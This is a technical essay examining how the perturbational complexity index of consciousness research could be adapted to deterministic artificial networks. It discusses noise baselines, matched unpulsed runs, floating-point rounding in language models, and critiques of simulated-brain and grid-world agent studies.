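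The signal-to-noise filter fails first. Once the experimenter has subtracted the average before the pulse, a constant baseline is zero and so is its strength. The ratio then divides by zero. Most software returns infinity, which is greater than 1.1, so every component that responds at all passes the filter. (Without the subtraction the result could be worse. A unit that sits at 5 and drops to 3 after the pulse is weaker during its response than before it, and the filter might discard it.)

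The penalty also disappears. All moments of a constant baseline are at distance zero from one another, so no threshold separates them and the baseline has no transitions. The value of k, which Comolatti and colleagues tuned on human data, therefore no longer matters.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a component has eight samples after the pulse and alternates between 0 and some height. In one case the baseline also alternates, between 0 and 1, and in the other it is constant. The table gives the result of the formula, leaving the filter aside:

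| Height of the response | Score with the alternating baseline | Score with the constant baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.0000001 | 0 | 7 |

A response of height 2 makes seven transitions, and a threshold between 1 and 2 counts all of them and none of the baseline's. At height 1, any threshold that counts the response's transitions also counts seven in the baseline, which count as 8.4, so the largest possible difference is zero. With the constant baseline, a response of any height scores 7.

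The constant baseline makes PCI-ST insensitive to the size of the response. If every value in the response shrinks by the same factor, so do the distances and the best threshold, and the number of transitions stays the same. The 99 percent rule, the only remaining limit on the score, doesn't prevent this because it excludes only components that are weak relative to the rest of the same response.

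In most networks, a weak enough pulse produces a response proportional to its strength, so halving the pulse halves the response without changing its shape. As the pulse gets weaker, the score therefore approaches a fixed value and stays there until rounding errors dominate the response. In a brain, the score should instead fall to zero, as the significant activity did in Casali's tests with weak pulses.

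Irregular responses can also score high. A single component of 100 independent, normally distributed samples would score about 45, close to the average awake person's total over all components, if its baseline were constant. It would score about 0 if its baseline fluctuated in the same way.

The result can also depend on whether the software includes zero among the thresholds it searches. Suppose the response is a large step with a tiny ripple on it. If the 100 thresholds are evenly spaced from zero to the largest distance, the smallest one above zero is about 1 percent of that distance. A search that includes zero can count the transitions of a much finer ripple, but a search that starts one threshold higher misses them. This hardly matters in a brain, because the baseline also fluctuates at these small scales and the penalty cancels any transitions counted there.

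### Whether optimization replaces the baseline

Choosing the threshold by optimization solves one problem with deterministic networks, which is that a threshold of zero fills the table with ones. Even if the pulse reaches every unit, PCI-ST can still distinguish a varied response from a uniform one, because it measures how the activity changes and not just whether there is any. The optimization also requires no repeated trials.

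PCI-ST still needs a noise baseline. The original index uses a threshold to determine whether a response is large enough to count, while PCI-ST uses a signal-to-noise filter and a penalty, both of which depend on fluctuations before the pulse. The optimization only finds the scale at which the response stands out most from those fluctuations. When there are none, the response stands out at every scale, and the optimization selects the scale with the most transitions.

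In a deterministic network, any difference from a run without the pulse is a real effect of the pulse, so the score can describe the response's shape without a significance test. Without that test, the score measures how varied the pulse's effects are, however small. A brain's score also reflects whether the effects are strong enough to stand out from the brain's own activity, so the two scores would not measure the same property even if every setting were identical.

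To make the network's score depend on the size of its response, an experimenter has to choose a scale that a brain recording would have supplied. One option is to add noise to the network, which would bring back both the filter and the penalty. A simpler option, apparently untested, is to forbid thresholds below a fixed minimum, such as the smallest change in activity that alters the network's output.

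## Comparison with an identical run without the pulse

An experimenter who cannot estimate noise from the recording before the pulse can run the system again without the pulse. Breyton and colleagues did this with a simulated brain, and it is even easier with a digital network.

### A simulated brain with two levels of activity

The simulation has 84 regions, and the connections between them follow the nerve tracts of one healthy person. Each region represents a large population of neurons by its average firing rate r and average membrane potential v:

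dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η + Jr + I − (πr)²

I is the input from other regions, scaled by a coupling parameter G. The constants are Δ = 1, η = −5 and J = 15. Each region also receives random noise of strength σ.

With these constants, a region with no input and no noise can settle at either of two stable firing rates, about 0.08 and 1.03 in the model's own units. Noise and input from other regions push it from one level to the other. When G is low, regions switch almost independently. When G is high, most stay at the upper level in a fixed pattern. In between, groups of regions switch together in cascades that vary in size and duration.

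Breyton and colleagues mark a region as 1 whenever its firing rate is above 0.7. They chose this threshold by visual inspection to limit both false positives and false negatives, so it is not based on a null distribution or an error rate. However, it lies well inside the gap between the two firing-rate levels, and other values in the gap would probably sort most moments the same way. For spontaneous brain recordings, which have no such gap, they used a cutoff of three standard deviations.

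No reviewer questioned the 0.7 threshold in the published reviews. Breyton and colleagues added a numerical measure of the cascades after one reviewer objected that they had identified them by eye.

A fixed threshold like this is attractive for a deterministic network because it needs no noise. But it works here because the regions have two distinct levels, and many artificial units vary continuously. It also marks a region as active whatever the cause, so a 1 may be part of a cascade that was already under way, whereas in Casali's procedure a 1 means that the pulse probably had an effect.

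### Dividing one score by the other

To separate the pulse's effect from this spontaneous activity, Breyton and colleagues compute PCI twice. They apply a brief current to one region, score the activity of the whole network over the next ten seconds, and then score the same ten seconds of the matched run. The result, which they call sPCI, is a ratio:

sPCI = PCI with the pulse / PCI of the matched run

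The shared random seed gives both runs the same noise. With different seeds, the runs would drift apart even without a pulse, and the ratio would mix that drift with the pulse's effect. A shared seed only works if both runs use their random numbers in the same order. This is easy to arrange when the simulation draws the same number of random values at every step, but harder when the pulse can change how many it draws.

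The ratio peaked near G = 0.55, where a pulse could raise complexity up to fivefold. In the examples with weak coupling (G = 0.27) and strong coupling (G = 0.65), the pulse did little or nothing and the ratio was 1. Near the peak, a pulse could also lower complexity, because it sometimes stopped a cascade instead of starting one.

Ten seconds is much longer than the few hundred milliseconds that researchers score in people. Breyton and colleagues call this a major limitation, though they don't think it affects their conclusion, since the model has no specific timescale.

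A more basic problem is that a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the pulse had no effect. Suppose the pulse turned every 1 in the table into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The two runs would differ in every cell, but swapping the digits changes neither the Lempel–Ziv count nor the source entropy, so the ratio would be exactly 1. The ratio would also be close to 1 in the more likely case that the pulse replaced one irregular pattern with another equally irregular one. The plotted activity shows that the pulse did little at weak and strong coupling, but the ratio alone could not have shown this.

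The ratio can also change greatly when the number of patterns hardly changes. Breyton and colleagues report that some very low ratios at low noise are artifacts, because the pulse strongly changed the factor that normalizes the score. For example, suppose the matched run produces a table of 84 regions by 1,000 moments with a single 1 in it. Its Lempel–Ziv count is 3 or 4, but its source entropy is so low that its PCI is also about 3 or 4. If the pulse keeps one region active for 500 moments, the count is 4, but the higher source entropy lowers PCI to about 0.015. The ratio is then roughly 0.005, although both tables are very simple. The minimum source entropy that Casali requires would have excluded both.

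### More trials near the peak

For each combination of G and σ, Breyton and colleagues report the highest ratio across all trials and stimulated regions. To save computing time, they stimulated 17 of the 68 cortical regions. They ran 140 trials per region for G between 0.52 and 0.57 and σ between 0.022 and 0.039, but only 6 per region elsewhere. The reported value is therefore the highest of 2,380 ratios for each combination near the peak and the highest of 102 for each of the others.

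A maximum tends to grow with the number of draws, so this design would produce some peak even if the pulse had the same effects everywhere. To estimate its size, suppose the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed around zero, with the same spread for all combinations. If 2,380 independent draws give a maximum of about 5, then 102 draws give about 3.2. The real draws are not fully independent, because pulses to different regions at the same moment share one matched run. If all 17 regions gave the same ratio at any given moment, the comparison would be between 140 draws and 6, and the 6 draws would give a maximum of about 2.2.

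The extra trials could therefore exaggerate the peak considerably, but they could not create all of it, since the ratios far from the peak show no notable change in complexity. The lowest ratios also occur near G = 0.55, but this is weaker support than it seems, because extra trials tend to lower the minimum as well as raise the maximum.

Simulations without a pulse provide better support. Breyton and colleagues measured "fluidity", which is how much the pattern of correlations between regions changes over time, and found that it peaked at about the same coupling, which the number of trials could not have caused. In 15 volunteers, fluidity also separated wakefulness and ketamine anaesthesia from propofol and xenon anaesthesia. People reported dreams after ketamine but nothing after propofol or xenon. Rescoring six randomly chosen trials per region near the peak would show how much of the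 fivefold rise is due to the extra trials.

The reviews don't mention the unequal numbers of trials. One reviewer asked about the maximum, but was concerned that the score used the activity of a single region. Breyton and colleagues clarified that each pulse goes to one region and that the score covers the whole network.

Breyton and colleagues anticipate the objection that noise levels differ between their simulations with and without stimulation. They reply that noise only keeps the network moving through its possible states and doesn't change what those states are. This is a reasonable defence of where the peak lies, but not of the size of the ratio, because noise affects how often regions cross 0.7 in the matched run, and that run's score is the denominator.

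### Subtracting the matched run

In a deterministic network, subtracting the run without the pulse from the run with it isolates the pulse's effect exactly. Dividing the runs' scores can miss that effect. If the pulse reversed every unit, the ratio would be 1 even though the two runs differed in every cell.

To get an exact difference, the experimenter has to keep everything except the pulse the same. The simplest way may be to put both runs in the same batch, the group of inputs that the computer processes together. Thinking Machines Lab reports that with most matrix multiplication routines, an input's result depends on the size of the batch but not on the input's position in it. A quick check is to leave the pulse out of both runs, which should make every difference zero.

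If the pulse changes a word that a language model generates, the two runs continue from different texts, and most of the later difference between them comes from processing different words. This effect of the pulse is much less direct, and feeding both runs the same text removes it.

Subtracting the run without the pulse still doesn't show how large a difference must be to count as significant, and with a threshold of zero the table mostly records how the network is connected. The pattern is easy to predict in most language models, which are transformers. They process text in layers, and each token can receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. Outside the pulsed layer, a pulse to one token therefore changes only that token and all later ones in the layers above.

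For example, a table might have 2,000 units and 100 tokens, with half the units in layers above the pulse and half below, and the pulse applied to the 51st token. If every unit the pulse can reach changes at least slightly, a quarter of the cells are ones. They form a solid block with a Lempel–Ziv count of 4 or 5, which gives a PCI of about 0.0005. A trained model and one with random weights would get the same score. If the table includes only units and tokens that the pulse can reach, every cell is 1 and PCI is undefined.

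The experimenter therefore needs a threshold above zero. Rounding error might seem a natural choice, because it causes the only fluctuations in a digital network that nobody has added deliberately.

### Why the same sum gives different results

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and a scale factor. The gap between one number and the next is therefore roughly proportional to the number's size. The gap just above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the 32-bit format and about 0.0078 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

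With gaps this wide, the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which bfloat16 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added to 0.0016 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

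The order of addition changes with the batch size because of how a graphics processor divides work among its cores. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and add up the partial results.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

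In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the machine instructions and found that most routines add in 32-bit precision internally, even in a 16-bit model. They report that most of the rounding happens between routines, where each result is cut to 16 bits before the next routine reads it, and that this causes the larger errors.

### How large the rounding floor is

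Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much batch size alone changes a model's internal activity. He ran three models on the same texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16 and compared the activity at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the median size of the difference as a fraction of the activity itself:

| Format | Gap just above 1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
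|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | no valid result |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |

(Gemma has no float16 result because some of its values exceeded the largest number the format can hold.)

The size of the differences closely follows the precision of the number format. Float16 has three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, so the gaps between adjacent representable numbers are 8 times smaller. The measured differences were 7.8 times smaller in float16 for Llama and 7.7 times smaller for Qwen. In both formats, the typical change was about 2 to 4 gaps per value.

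These differences also behave somewhat like noise. In the 16-bit formats, changing the batch size from 4 to 8, from 8 to 16, or from 4 to 16 had about the same effect. If a larger batch pushed the activity steadily in one direction, the change from 4 to 16 should have had about as much effect as the other two combined. Khatri concludes that each batch size is like an independent draw of rounding noise.

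An experimenter could build a null distribution by running the network without the pulse at many batch sizes and computing the differences between runs. The threshold would be the 99th percentile of those differences. Nobody seems to have tried this with PCI, and the measurements suggest two difficulties. With 32-bit numbers, two of the three models gave almost exactly the same activity at every batch size, so the null distribution would again have almost no width. With bfloat16, rounding can change the text. Khatri found that a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs had diverged. If the null distribution included those runs, its upper percentiles would mostly measure differences between texts.

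How the floor varies with depth is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found that the error grew exponentially from layer to layer, but in Khatri's measurements it grew by a median of only 1 percent per layer. Part of the disagreement may arise because Zhu and colleagues measured the squared error itself, whereas Khatri divided the error by the size of the activity, which often increases with depth. A single threshold could therefore be too strict in some layers and too lenient in others, so scaling each layer separately seems safer.

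### Whether the floor describes the network

The size of the floor depends partly on the network and partly on the format. *Induced Numerical Instability* separates the two in a bound on the error of a computed function f with input x:

error ≤ L · ε · ‖x‖ + ε · ‖f(x)‖ + terms in ε²

As *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) explains, the first term is rounding error carried through from the function's input, and the second is error from rounding the result. The bars denote the size of a vector. ε is the relative rounding error of the number format, which the engineer chooses, and L is a property of the network, the most the function can magnify a small change in its input.

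The choice of number format can greatly change the rounding floor, because the gaps between adjacent numbers are 65,536 times as wide in bfloat16 as in the 32-bit format. A response one thousandth the size of the ongoing activity would be far above the floor in 32-bit numbers and below it in bfloat16. Converting a model from one format to the other could therefore change its PCI a great deal, even if the model performs almost equally well in both.

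In his main experiment, Khatri trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect spam or judge the sentiment of film reviews from the models' internal activity. Changing the batch size or number format never shifted the accuracy of probes that read the prompt by more than 0.47 percentage points. The information these probes relied on therefore survived a change in number format, even though that change would move a rounding-based threshold by several orders of magnitude.

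The floor may still matter, because a difference that disappears in rounding cannot pass from one part of a network to another. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* by making extremely small changes to the inputs of language models. Even with 32-bit numbers, most changes left the final layer exactly as it was, while a few caused sudden jumps.

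They also found that the direction of a change mattered only if the change was large enough. At a size of 0.1, the network amplified some directions much more than others, as expected from its weights. At 10⁻¹⁰, very different directions produced similar growth because rounding dominated the response. The pattern of the response to a weak pulse can therefore come mostly from rounding. Subtracting the run without the pulse would correctly attribute that response to the pulse, but the pattern would be little help in understanding how the network processes signals, and it could still score high if it were irregular. The rounding floor is therefore a useful lower limit for the threshold, though the right threshold may be much higher.

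Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, view rounding noise more favourably. They argue that unrepeatable runs give a language model a lifelike quality, and that unpredictability may contribute to its abilities. On this view, rounding differences would be part of a network's activity, much as spontaneous fluctuations are part of a brain's, and would make a suitable baseline.

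They also propose a test that counts against this use. Under this test, randomness has no constructive role if engineers can remove it without affecting the system's behaviour. The experiments at Thinking Machines Lab removed it, and the model still answered the question about Feynman. In a separate experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Training went smoothly when the numbers matched bit for bit between generating answers and learning from them, but collapsed when they didn't match, unless the lab added a correction. These are only a few experiments, but they show no sign that the models benefited from rounding noise.

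The source of the unpredictability is also a problem for the comparison with a brain. Karelin and colleagues attribute it partly to processor cores finishing in an arbitrary order. But Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model normally computes its output without any operation that depends on that order. The unpredictability comes instead from the number of requests other users send, which is not a property of the network.

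A better threshold might be the smallest change that alters the network's output, which has already been suggested as a minimum for PCI-ST. Zhu and colleagues tested how often rounding errors changed a model's answers to medical exam questions. Small errors had little effect, but errors above a certain size changed the answers much more often. Such a threshold would depend much less on the number format, because it compares the response with the size of change that affects the model's output.

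The result of this comparison would depend heavily on the prompt. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Under a different hardware or batch setting, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, and it output "have". When two words are this close, even rounding noise changes the output, so almost any response to a pulse would count as significant. On a prompt where one word is much more probable than the others, a pulse could disturb much of the network without changing the output, so the response would not count.

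## Trained agents scored without a noise baseline

Phua's experiments on grid-world agents are among the few that apply a PCI-like score to trained artificial networks. His workspace agent, modelled on a leading theory of consciousness, scored less than half as high as two simpler agents. Phua takes this as a warning against transferring PCI to artificial networks without adapting it. But the procedure described in his methods section has no matched run or null distribution, so it is hard to tell how much of any agent's score is a response to the pulse.

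### The agents and their task

Phua built the agents to find out what the mechanisms proposed by different theories do, and he doesn't claim that any of them is conscious. The feedforward agent chooses each action from its current observation and has no memory. The recurrent agent also carries a hidden state from one step to the next.

The workspace agent follows global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when a central store with limited capacity makes it available to the rest of the brain. The agent's store has four slots of 16 numbers each, and each slot keeps its contents until the agent overwrites them. A fourth agent adds a self-model, a small network that summarizes the agent's internal state. This follows higher-order theories, in which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it.

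The agents move around an empty five-by-five room in MiniGrid, a program for building simple two-dimensional worlds. In an episode of at most 32 steps, an agent briefly sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It has to remember both while it moves, then report the colour at one signal and the object at a later one. Phua trained 20 agents of each type, from different random seeds, to copy a hand-written program that solves the task perfectly.

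When Phua first used this task, he sent the cues only to the workspace, to make sure that the agent depended on the workspace. The feedforward and recurrent agents had no workspace, so they never received the cues. They chose the right action at 16.1 and 15.2 percent of steps, close to the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among seven actions, while the workspace agent chose it at 90.7 percent. If the complexity test used the same wiring, it compared an agent that could do the task with two that could not.

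### Noise as the pulse

Phua computes his score, PCI-A, by injecting a pulse of noise into the workspace, recording the states the workspace then passes through, binarizing the record and compressing it with a gzip-style algorithm. The size of the compressed file gives the score. The published scores are mostly below 1, so he must also have rescaled the file size, which would normally be a number of bytes.

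Phua's agents receive noise only as the perturbation, so the noise can't be used to measure how much their activity would vary without a stimulus. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, which bases its method on Casali's, instead applies the same square wave in every trial and takes its baseline from noise in the simulated brain.

If the recording includes the moment of injection, a noisy pulse also adds complexity to the record before the agent has processed it, because random numbers are hard to compress. Averaging over trials, as Casali does, would remove this added complexity only if each trial used a fresh draw of noise, and it would then remove much of the response as well.

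In the methods section, Phua writes only that he binarizes the trajectory. His threshold might have been zero, each unit's average, or one cutoff for all units, and these rules could produce very different tables from the same activity.

The description also does not specify what he perturbed and recorded in the two agents that have no workspace. In a later test of noise tolerance, he added noise to the hidden state of a recurrent agent without a workspace, and he may have done the same here. The feedforward agent has no such state, so he must have recorded from somewhere else, perhaps an ordinary layer of units.

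The tables may therefore differ in size as well as in kind, and short strings tend to score too high. Four slots of 16 numbers over 32 steps give at most 2,048 digits, compared with about 318,000 in a human recording. Two agents with equally random activity could get different scores just because one has more units.

### The low score of the workspace agent

Phua reports these raw scores, with the standard deviation over 20 seeds:

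| Agent | Raw PCI-A |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The gap between the workspace agent and the recurrent agent is more than 20 times the standard deviation of either, so chance differences between seeds cannot explain it. The feedforward and recurrent agents are much harder to rank because their means differ by 0.06, about one and a half standard errors.

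One would expect the opposite if a more integrated network gave a more complex response. Phua suggests several reasons, which could all be true. Because many parts of the agent depend on one shared state, their activity becomes redundant and compresses well. The bottleneck and the normalization of its values may also push activity back towards a few patterns useful for the task, so that a disturbance dies away instead of branching out. The simpler agents may also score high because they are failing, particularly if the pulse pushes them into situations they never met in training, where their behaviour becomes erratic.

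He concludes that the result depends on this implementation and setting and does not refute PCI as a measure of brains. A brain has rich spontaneous activity and many channels, whereas PCI-A measures the compressibility of one internal trajectory in an engineered network. He thinks researchers should establish which perturbations and recordings make the score rise with integration before using it to compare artificial systems.

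That conclusion seems right whichever of his explanations is correct, but the explanations need more support. Only one of them, that disturbances die away, is specifically about the response to a pulse. Redundant activity would compress well with or without a pulse, and an agent that doesn't know the cues may behave erratically even without a pulse.

### Activity that the pulse did not cause

A rival explanation is that PCI-A mostly measures activity that would have occurred without the pulse. An agent walking around a room sees something different at almost every step, so its internal activity keeps changing. Without a baseline, the binarized record can include all of this activity along with the response to the pulse.

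The feedforward agent gives the best reason to take this seriously. It has no memory, so its activity at each step after a brief pulse depends only on its current view, which the pulse can affect only by changing the agent's actions. If the pulse lasted one step and the recording continued for many, most of the 0.84 must come from the agent's ordinary response to a changing view, even if the pulse altered its route. This follows from the architecture, but nobody seems to have measured it.

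The workspace could also score low simply because its contents rarely change. Phua notes that the agent rarely writes cues to the workspace and that the slots seldom fill up in such short episodes. A slot that holds its contents produces long runs of identical digits, which compress well whether or not anyone perturbs the agent.

Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, calculate how strongly such persistence affects the score. For a very long random string that has as many ones as zeros and switches from one digit to the other with probability q at each step, the normalized complexity is H(q), the source entropy formula with the probability of a switch in place of the share of ones. It is 0.33 when q is about 0.06, or roughly two switches in 32 steps. A unit that changed its digit only twice in an episode could therefore score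 about as low as the workspace agent without any pulse. (Short strings would score somewhat higher, and a real table also has patterns across units.)

Brain recordings show the same dependence. In 51 volunteers who viewed pictures of faces, Montoya and colleagues found that single trials with more persistent activity had lower Lempel–Ziv complexity. The relation was about as strong before the picture appeared as during the evoked response. They filtered the signals to a narrow frequency band and did not compute PCI, but the result shows that a low score after a stimulus need not be caused by the stimulus.

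Complexity can still be worth measuring without a perturbation. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* applies Lempel–Ziv compression to resting brain activity and sets its threshold from the signal's own amplitude, in explicit contrast to Casali's pre-stimulus baseline. The result describes how varied spontaneous activity is, which PCI is not meant to measure, and the psilocybin experiment suggests that the two can diverge.

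The threshold alone could also create differences between the agents' scores. If Phua used one cutoff for all of them and rescaled the file size without dividing by source entropy, a completely random table would score H(p) with an ideal compressor, where p is its share of ones. Shares of 27, 23 and 6 percent would give 0.84, 0.78 and 0.33, the three published scores, even though no table would be more structured than the others. Nothing indicates that the agents had these shares; the calculation only shows how much an unreported share could matter without the division by source entropy.

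### How to separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to rerun every episode with the same agent, cues and random seed but no pulse, and score those runs too. If the workspace agent still scored about 0.33 and the others about 0.8, the ranking would reflect their ordinary activity. If all three scored about the same without the pulse and differed only with it, ordinary activity would not explain the ranking.

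The result may also be mixed, and similar scores can hide a real effect. In either case, the experimenter should subtract the matched run's activity from the activity in the run with the pulse. If the pulse makes the agent turn left instead of right, the agent sees a different part of the room from then on. The agent therefore needs the same views in both runs, just as a language model needs the same text. The experimenter can record the views in the run without the pulse and replay them in the run with it.

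If the views were held fixed, the feedforward agent's difference would be exactly zero at every step after a one-step pulse, so its response would fill at most one column of the table. The workspace agent might hold part of the disturbance in its slots for much longer, so the ranking of the agents could change or even reverse. The experimenter would still have to choose a threshold above zero for the differences.

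To test the effect of the threshold, the experimenter could report each table's share of ones and then shuffle its digits at random, which changes their arrangement but not the share. If the workspace agent's shuffled tables still scored about 0.33, their share of ones would explain the low score. If they scored much higher, the arrangement of the activity would explain it, though the pulse might not have caused that arrangement.

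A threshold that adapts to each unit would make the shares more alike. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* sets a separate threshold for each channel in each trial, based on the signal's average amplitude. Montoya and colleagues use the median, which makes about half the digits ones. The median works for comparing how the ones are arranged, but it cannot test significance because it marks about half the table as active even when the pulse has no effect.

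### Correct trials minus incorrect trials

Phua knew that failure could inflate the raw score, so as a control he subtracted each agent's average PCI-A on incorrect trials from its average on correct ones. He calls the difference ΔPCI. A positive ΔPCI means that the response to the pulse is more complex when the agent succeeds.

Comparing an agent with itself is an improvement because it removes any effect of architecture that lowers the score equally on every trial. It also makes differences in the number of units matter less. But both sets of trials include the pulse, so ΔPCI cannot isolate the pulse's effect. An agent that has lost track of a cue may wander differently from one that remembers it, and this difference would produce a nonzero ΔPCI even if the pulse had no effect.

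The pulse can also change whether a trial counts as correct or incorrect. In Phua's test of capacity, the unperturbed workspace agent got both reports right in 99.5 percent of episodes, or about three failures in 640. If he judged trials by the same standard for ΔPCI, the pulse would have caused most of the agent's errors. ΔPCI would then partly compare weak effects of the pulse with strong ones. Sorting trials by whether the agent succeeds in a matched run without the pulse would avoid this, but would leave almost no incorrect trials to compare for the workspace agent.

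Phua tested whether ΔPCI helps predict how much an agent's accuracy drops in conditions unlike those it trained on. A measure of how broadly information spreads across the workspace explained about 15 percent of the variation, and adding ΔPCI explained about 2 percent more. Even a useless predictor tends to explain a little by chance. With 80 agents, for example, it would add about 1 percent on average and at least 2 percent almost one time in five. Phua calls the contribution modest and describes ΔPCI as a practical check, without claiming that it measures integration.

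### Unequal tolerance of noise

Phua also tested how much noise the agents could withstand. He added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the workspace after the agent wrote to it and before the agent read from it, then raised σ until the accuracy of the agent's reports fell to 75 percent. The workspace values have a standard deviation of 1, so σ gives the size of the noise relative to the usual signal.

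The workspace agent fell to 75 percent at a σ of about 0.04 and was close to guessing at 0.10. Training it with dropout and a penalty on large weights, or with noise in the workspace, did not help. The agent with a self-model stayed above 80 percent even at 0.50, the largest value in the main test. In a smaller test with five seeds, two of the self-model agents fell to 75 percent at a σ of about 0.17, so the advantage is large but less uniform than the main result suggests.

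The agent was just as robust when Phua switched off its self-model and let it choose actions directly from the workspace, which suggests that its training matters more to its robustness than the self-model does. He attributes the weakness of the plain workspace agent to broadcasting, which spreads noise in the workspace to everything that reads it.

This is slightly at odds with his suggestion that the workspace damps disturbances and so gives simple responses. Both could be true if the slots soon return to their usual pattern, but only after the agent has acted on the noise. Recording how the slots differ from those in a matched run would show whether they return.

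The comparison of raw scores leaves out the workspace agent with a self-model, so it doesn't show how PCI-A differs between the two workspace agents. Even with that score, a pulse of the same size would not test both agents equally, since a σ of 0.10 ruins the reports of one and barely affects the other. Adding noise to such agents to create a baseline raises the same problem, because a σ that leaves one agent working normally may stop another from doing its task.

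## Noise injected into the network

Adding random numbers to a deterministic network's activity makes each run slightly different, so an experimenter can treat repeated runs as trials and bootstrap them like brain recordings. Nobody seems to have computed PCI on a trained artificial network this way. The evidence on how PCI would behave comes from calculation and from studies that added noise for other reasons.

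In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) simulated a brain of 998 nodes with a little Gaussian noise in every variable. They ran 200 trials of a 2-millisecond stimulus, each from a random starting state, and used the 400 milliseconds before the stimulus as the baseline. They bootstrapped this baseline, taking the largest average across nodes in each of 500 resamples, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. Analysts of brain recordings use much the same procedure, but with the 99th percentile.

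The injected noise probably contributes little to the baseline, because its standard deviation is 0.0000001, whereas the starting values range from −0.1 to 0.1. The model oscillates by itself, and every trial starts from a different state, so the stimulus arrives at a different point in the oscillation each time. Random starting states would create similar variation in an artificial network only if its activity also kept changing by itself. In a network that always settles into the same state, or has no memory, the injected noise has to supply all the variation between trials.

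### Where and how to add it

If only one layer receives noise, the layers before it still don't fluctuate, so their null distribution has zero width. Adding noise to every layer avoids this, but then the noise accumulates. In a linear network whose weights neither amplify nor damp the noise, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after every layer gives a total standard deviation of about 0.14 in the second layer and 0.32 in the tenth. A response of the same size could therefore be significant in an early layer but not in a late one.

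Noise also accumulates over time in a recurrent network. If a unit keeps 90 percent of its value from one step to the next and receives fresh noise with standard deviation σ at every step, its fluctuations grow until their standard deviation is about 2.3σ. The experimenter has to let the fluctuations reach that level before applying the pulse. Otherwise the baseline will be less noisy than the period after the pulse, and the added noise will look like a response.

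Proportional noise multiplies each unit's activity by a random factor near 1, so it scales with the activity. But unlike additive noise, it doesn't directly affect a unit that outputs zero. If such a unit stays silent throughout the baseline, any response in it counts as significant, however small.

The noise can be redrawn at every time step or drawn once and held for the whole trial. Noise held for the trial shifts a settled network to a slightly different resting state on each trial, and the activity then stays constant until the pulse. If the analyst subtracts each trial's own pre-pulse mean, the noise disappears from the baseline and the null distribution has zero width again.

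Breyton and colleagues used the same noise in the runs with and without the pulse. This isolates the response to the pulse but can't provide a null distribution. An experimenter could therefore measure the response using shared noise and set the threshold using pairs of unpulsed runs with different noise.

### The threshold and the number of trials

If the noise is Gaussian and independent from entry to entry, the threshold has a simple formula. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the noise where the experimenter records it. Without a response, each entry in the average of n trials has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the threshold is

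θ ≈ z · σ / √n

The value of z depends on how many entries the experimenter tests and what chance of a false positive is acceptable. For a 1 percent chance of at least one false positive among 1,000 entries, each entry must stay below the threshold with a probability of about 0.99999, which gives z ≈ 4.26. With σ = 0.1 and n = 100, θ is about 0.043.

This test is one-sided, so it marks only increases in activity. A test that also marks decreases needs a z of 4.42. The formula assumes the experimenter knows the unpulsed average almost exactly. If that average comes from another 100 runs with different noise, both averages contain noise and the threshold rises to 0.060.

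The number of entries has little influence. Going from 1,000 entries to the 318,000 of a human recording raises z only to 5.41. The number of trials matters far more, as a response that starts at 1 and halves at every step shows:

| Trials (σ = 0.1, 1,000 entries) | Threshold | Steps for which the response is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 5 |
| 150 | 0.035 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 8 |
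| 1,000,000 | 0.00043 | 12 |

The same reasoning applies to the simulated brain, because an average of 200 random draws is close to normally distributed even if the individual values are not. If Gaglioti and colleagues drew values for each node independently, as their description suggests, their threshold was about 0.29 standard deviations of the baseline.

In a network that responds almost linearly, the score depends largely on three values the experimenter chooses, which are the pulse size A, the noise level σ and the number of trials n. A pulse produces a response of A · g in a given unit, where g depends only on the network, and the unit counts as active if A · g is greater than z · σ / √n. The table of ones and zeros therefore depends on A, σ and n only through A√n/σ. Doubling the pulse size, halving the noise or quadrupling the number of trials has the same effect. Reports of the score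 should therefore include all three values.

An experimenter can also run any number of trials on a computer, whereas a session with a person is limited to about 150 pulses. Enough trials can bring θ arbitrarily close to zero, and the table then again shows little more than which units the pulse can reach.

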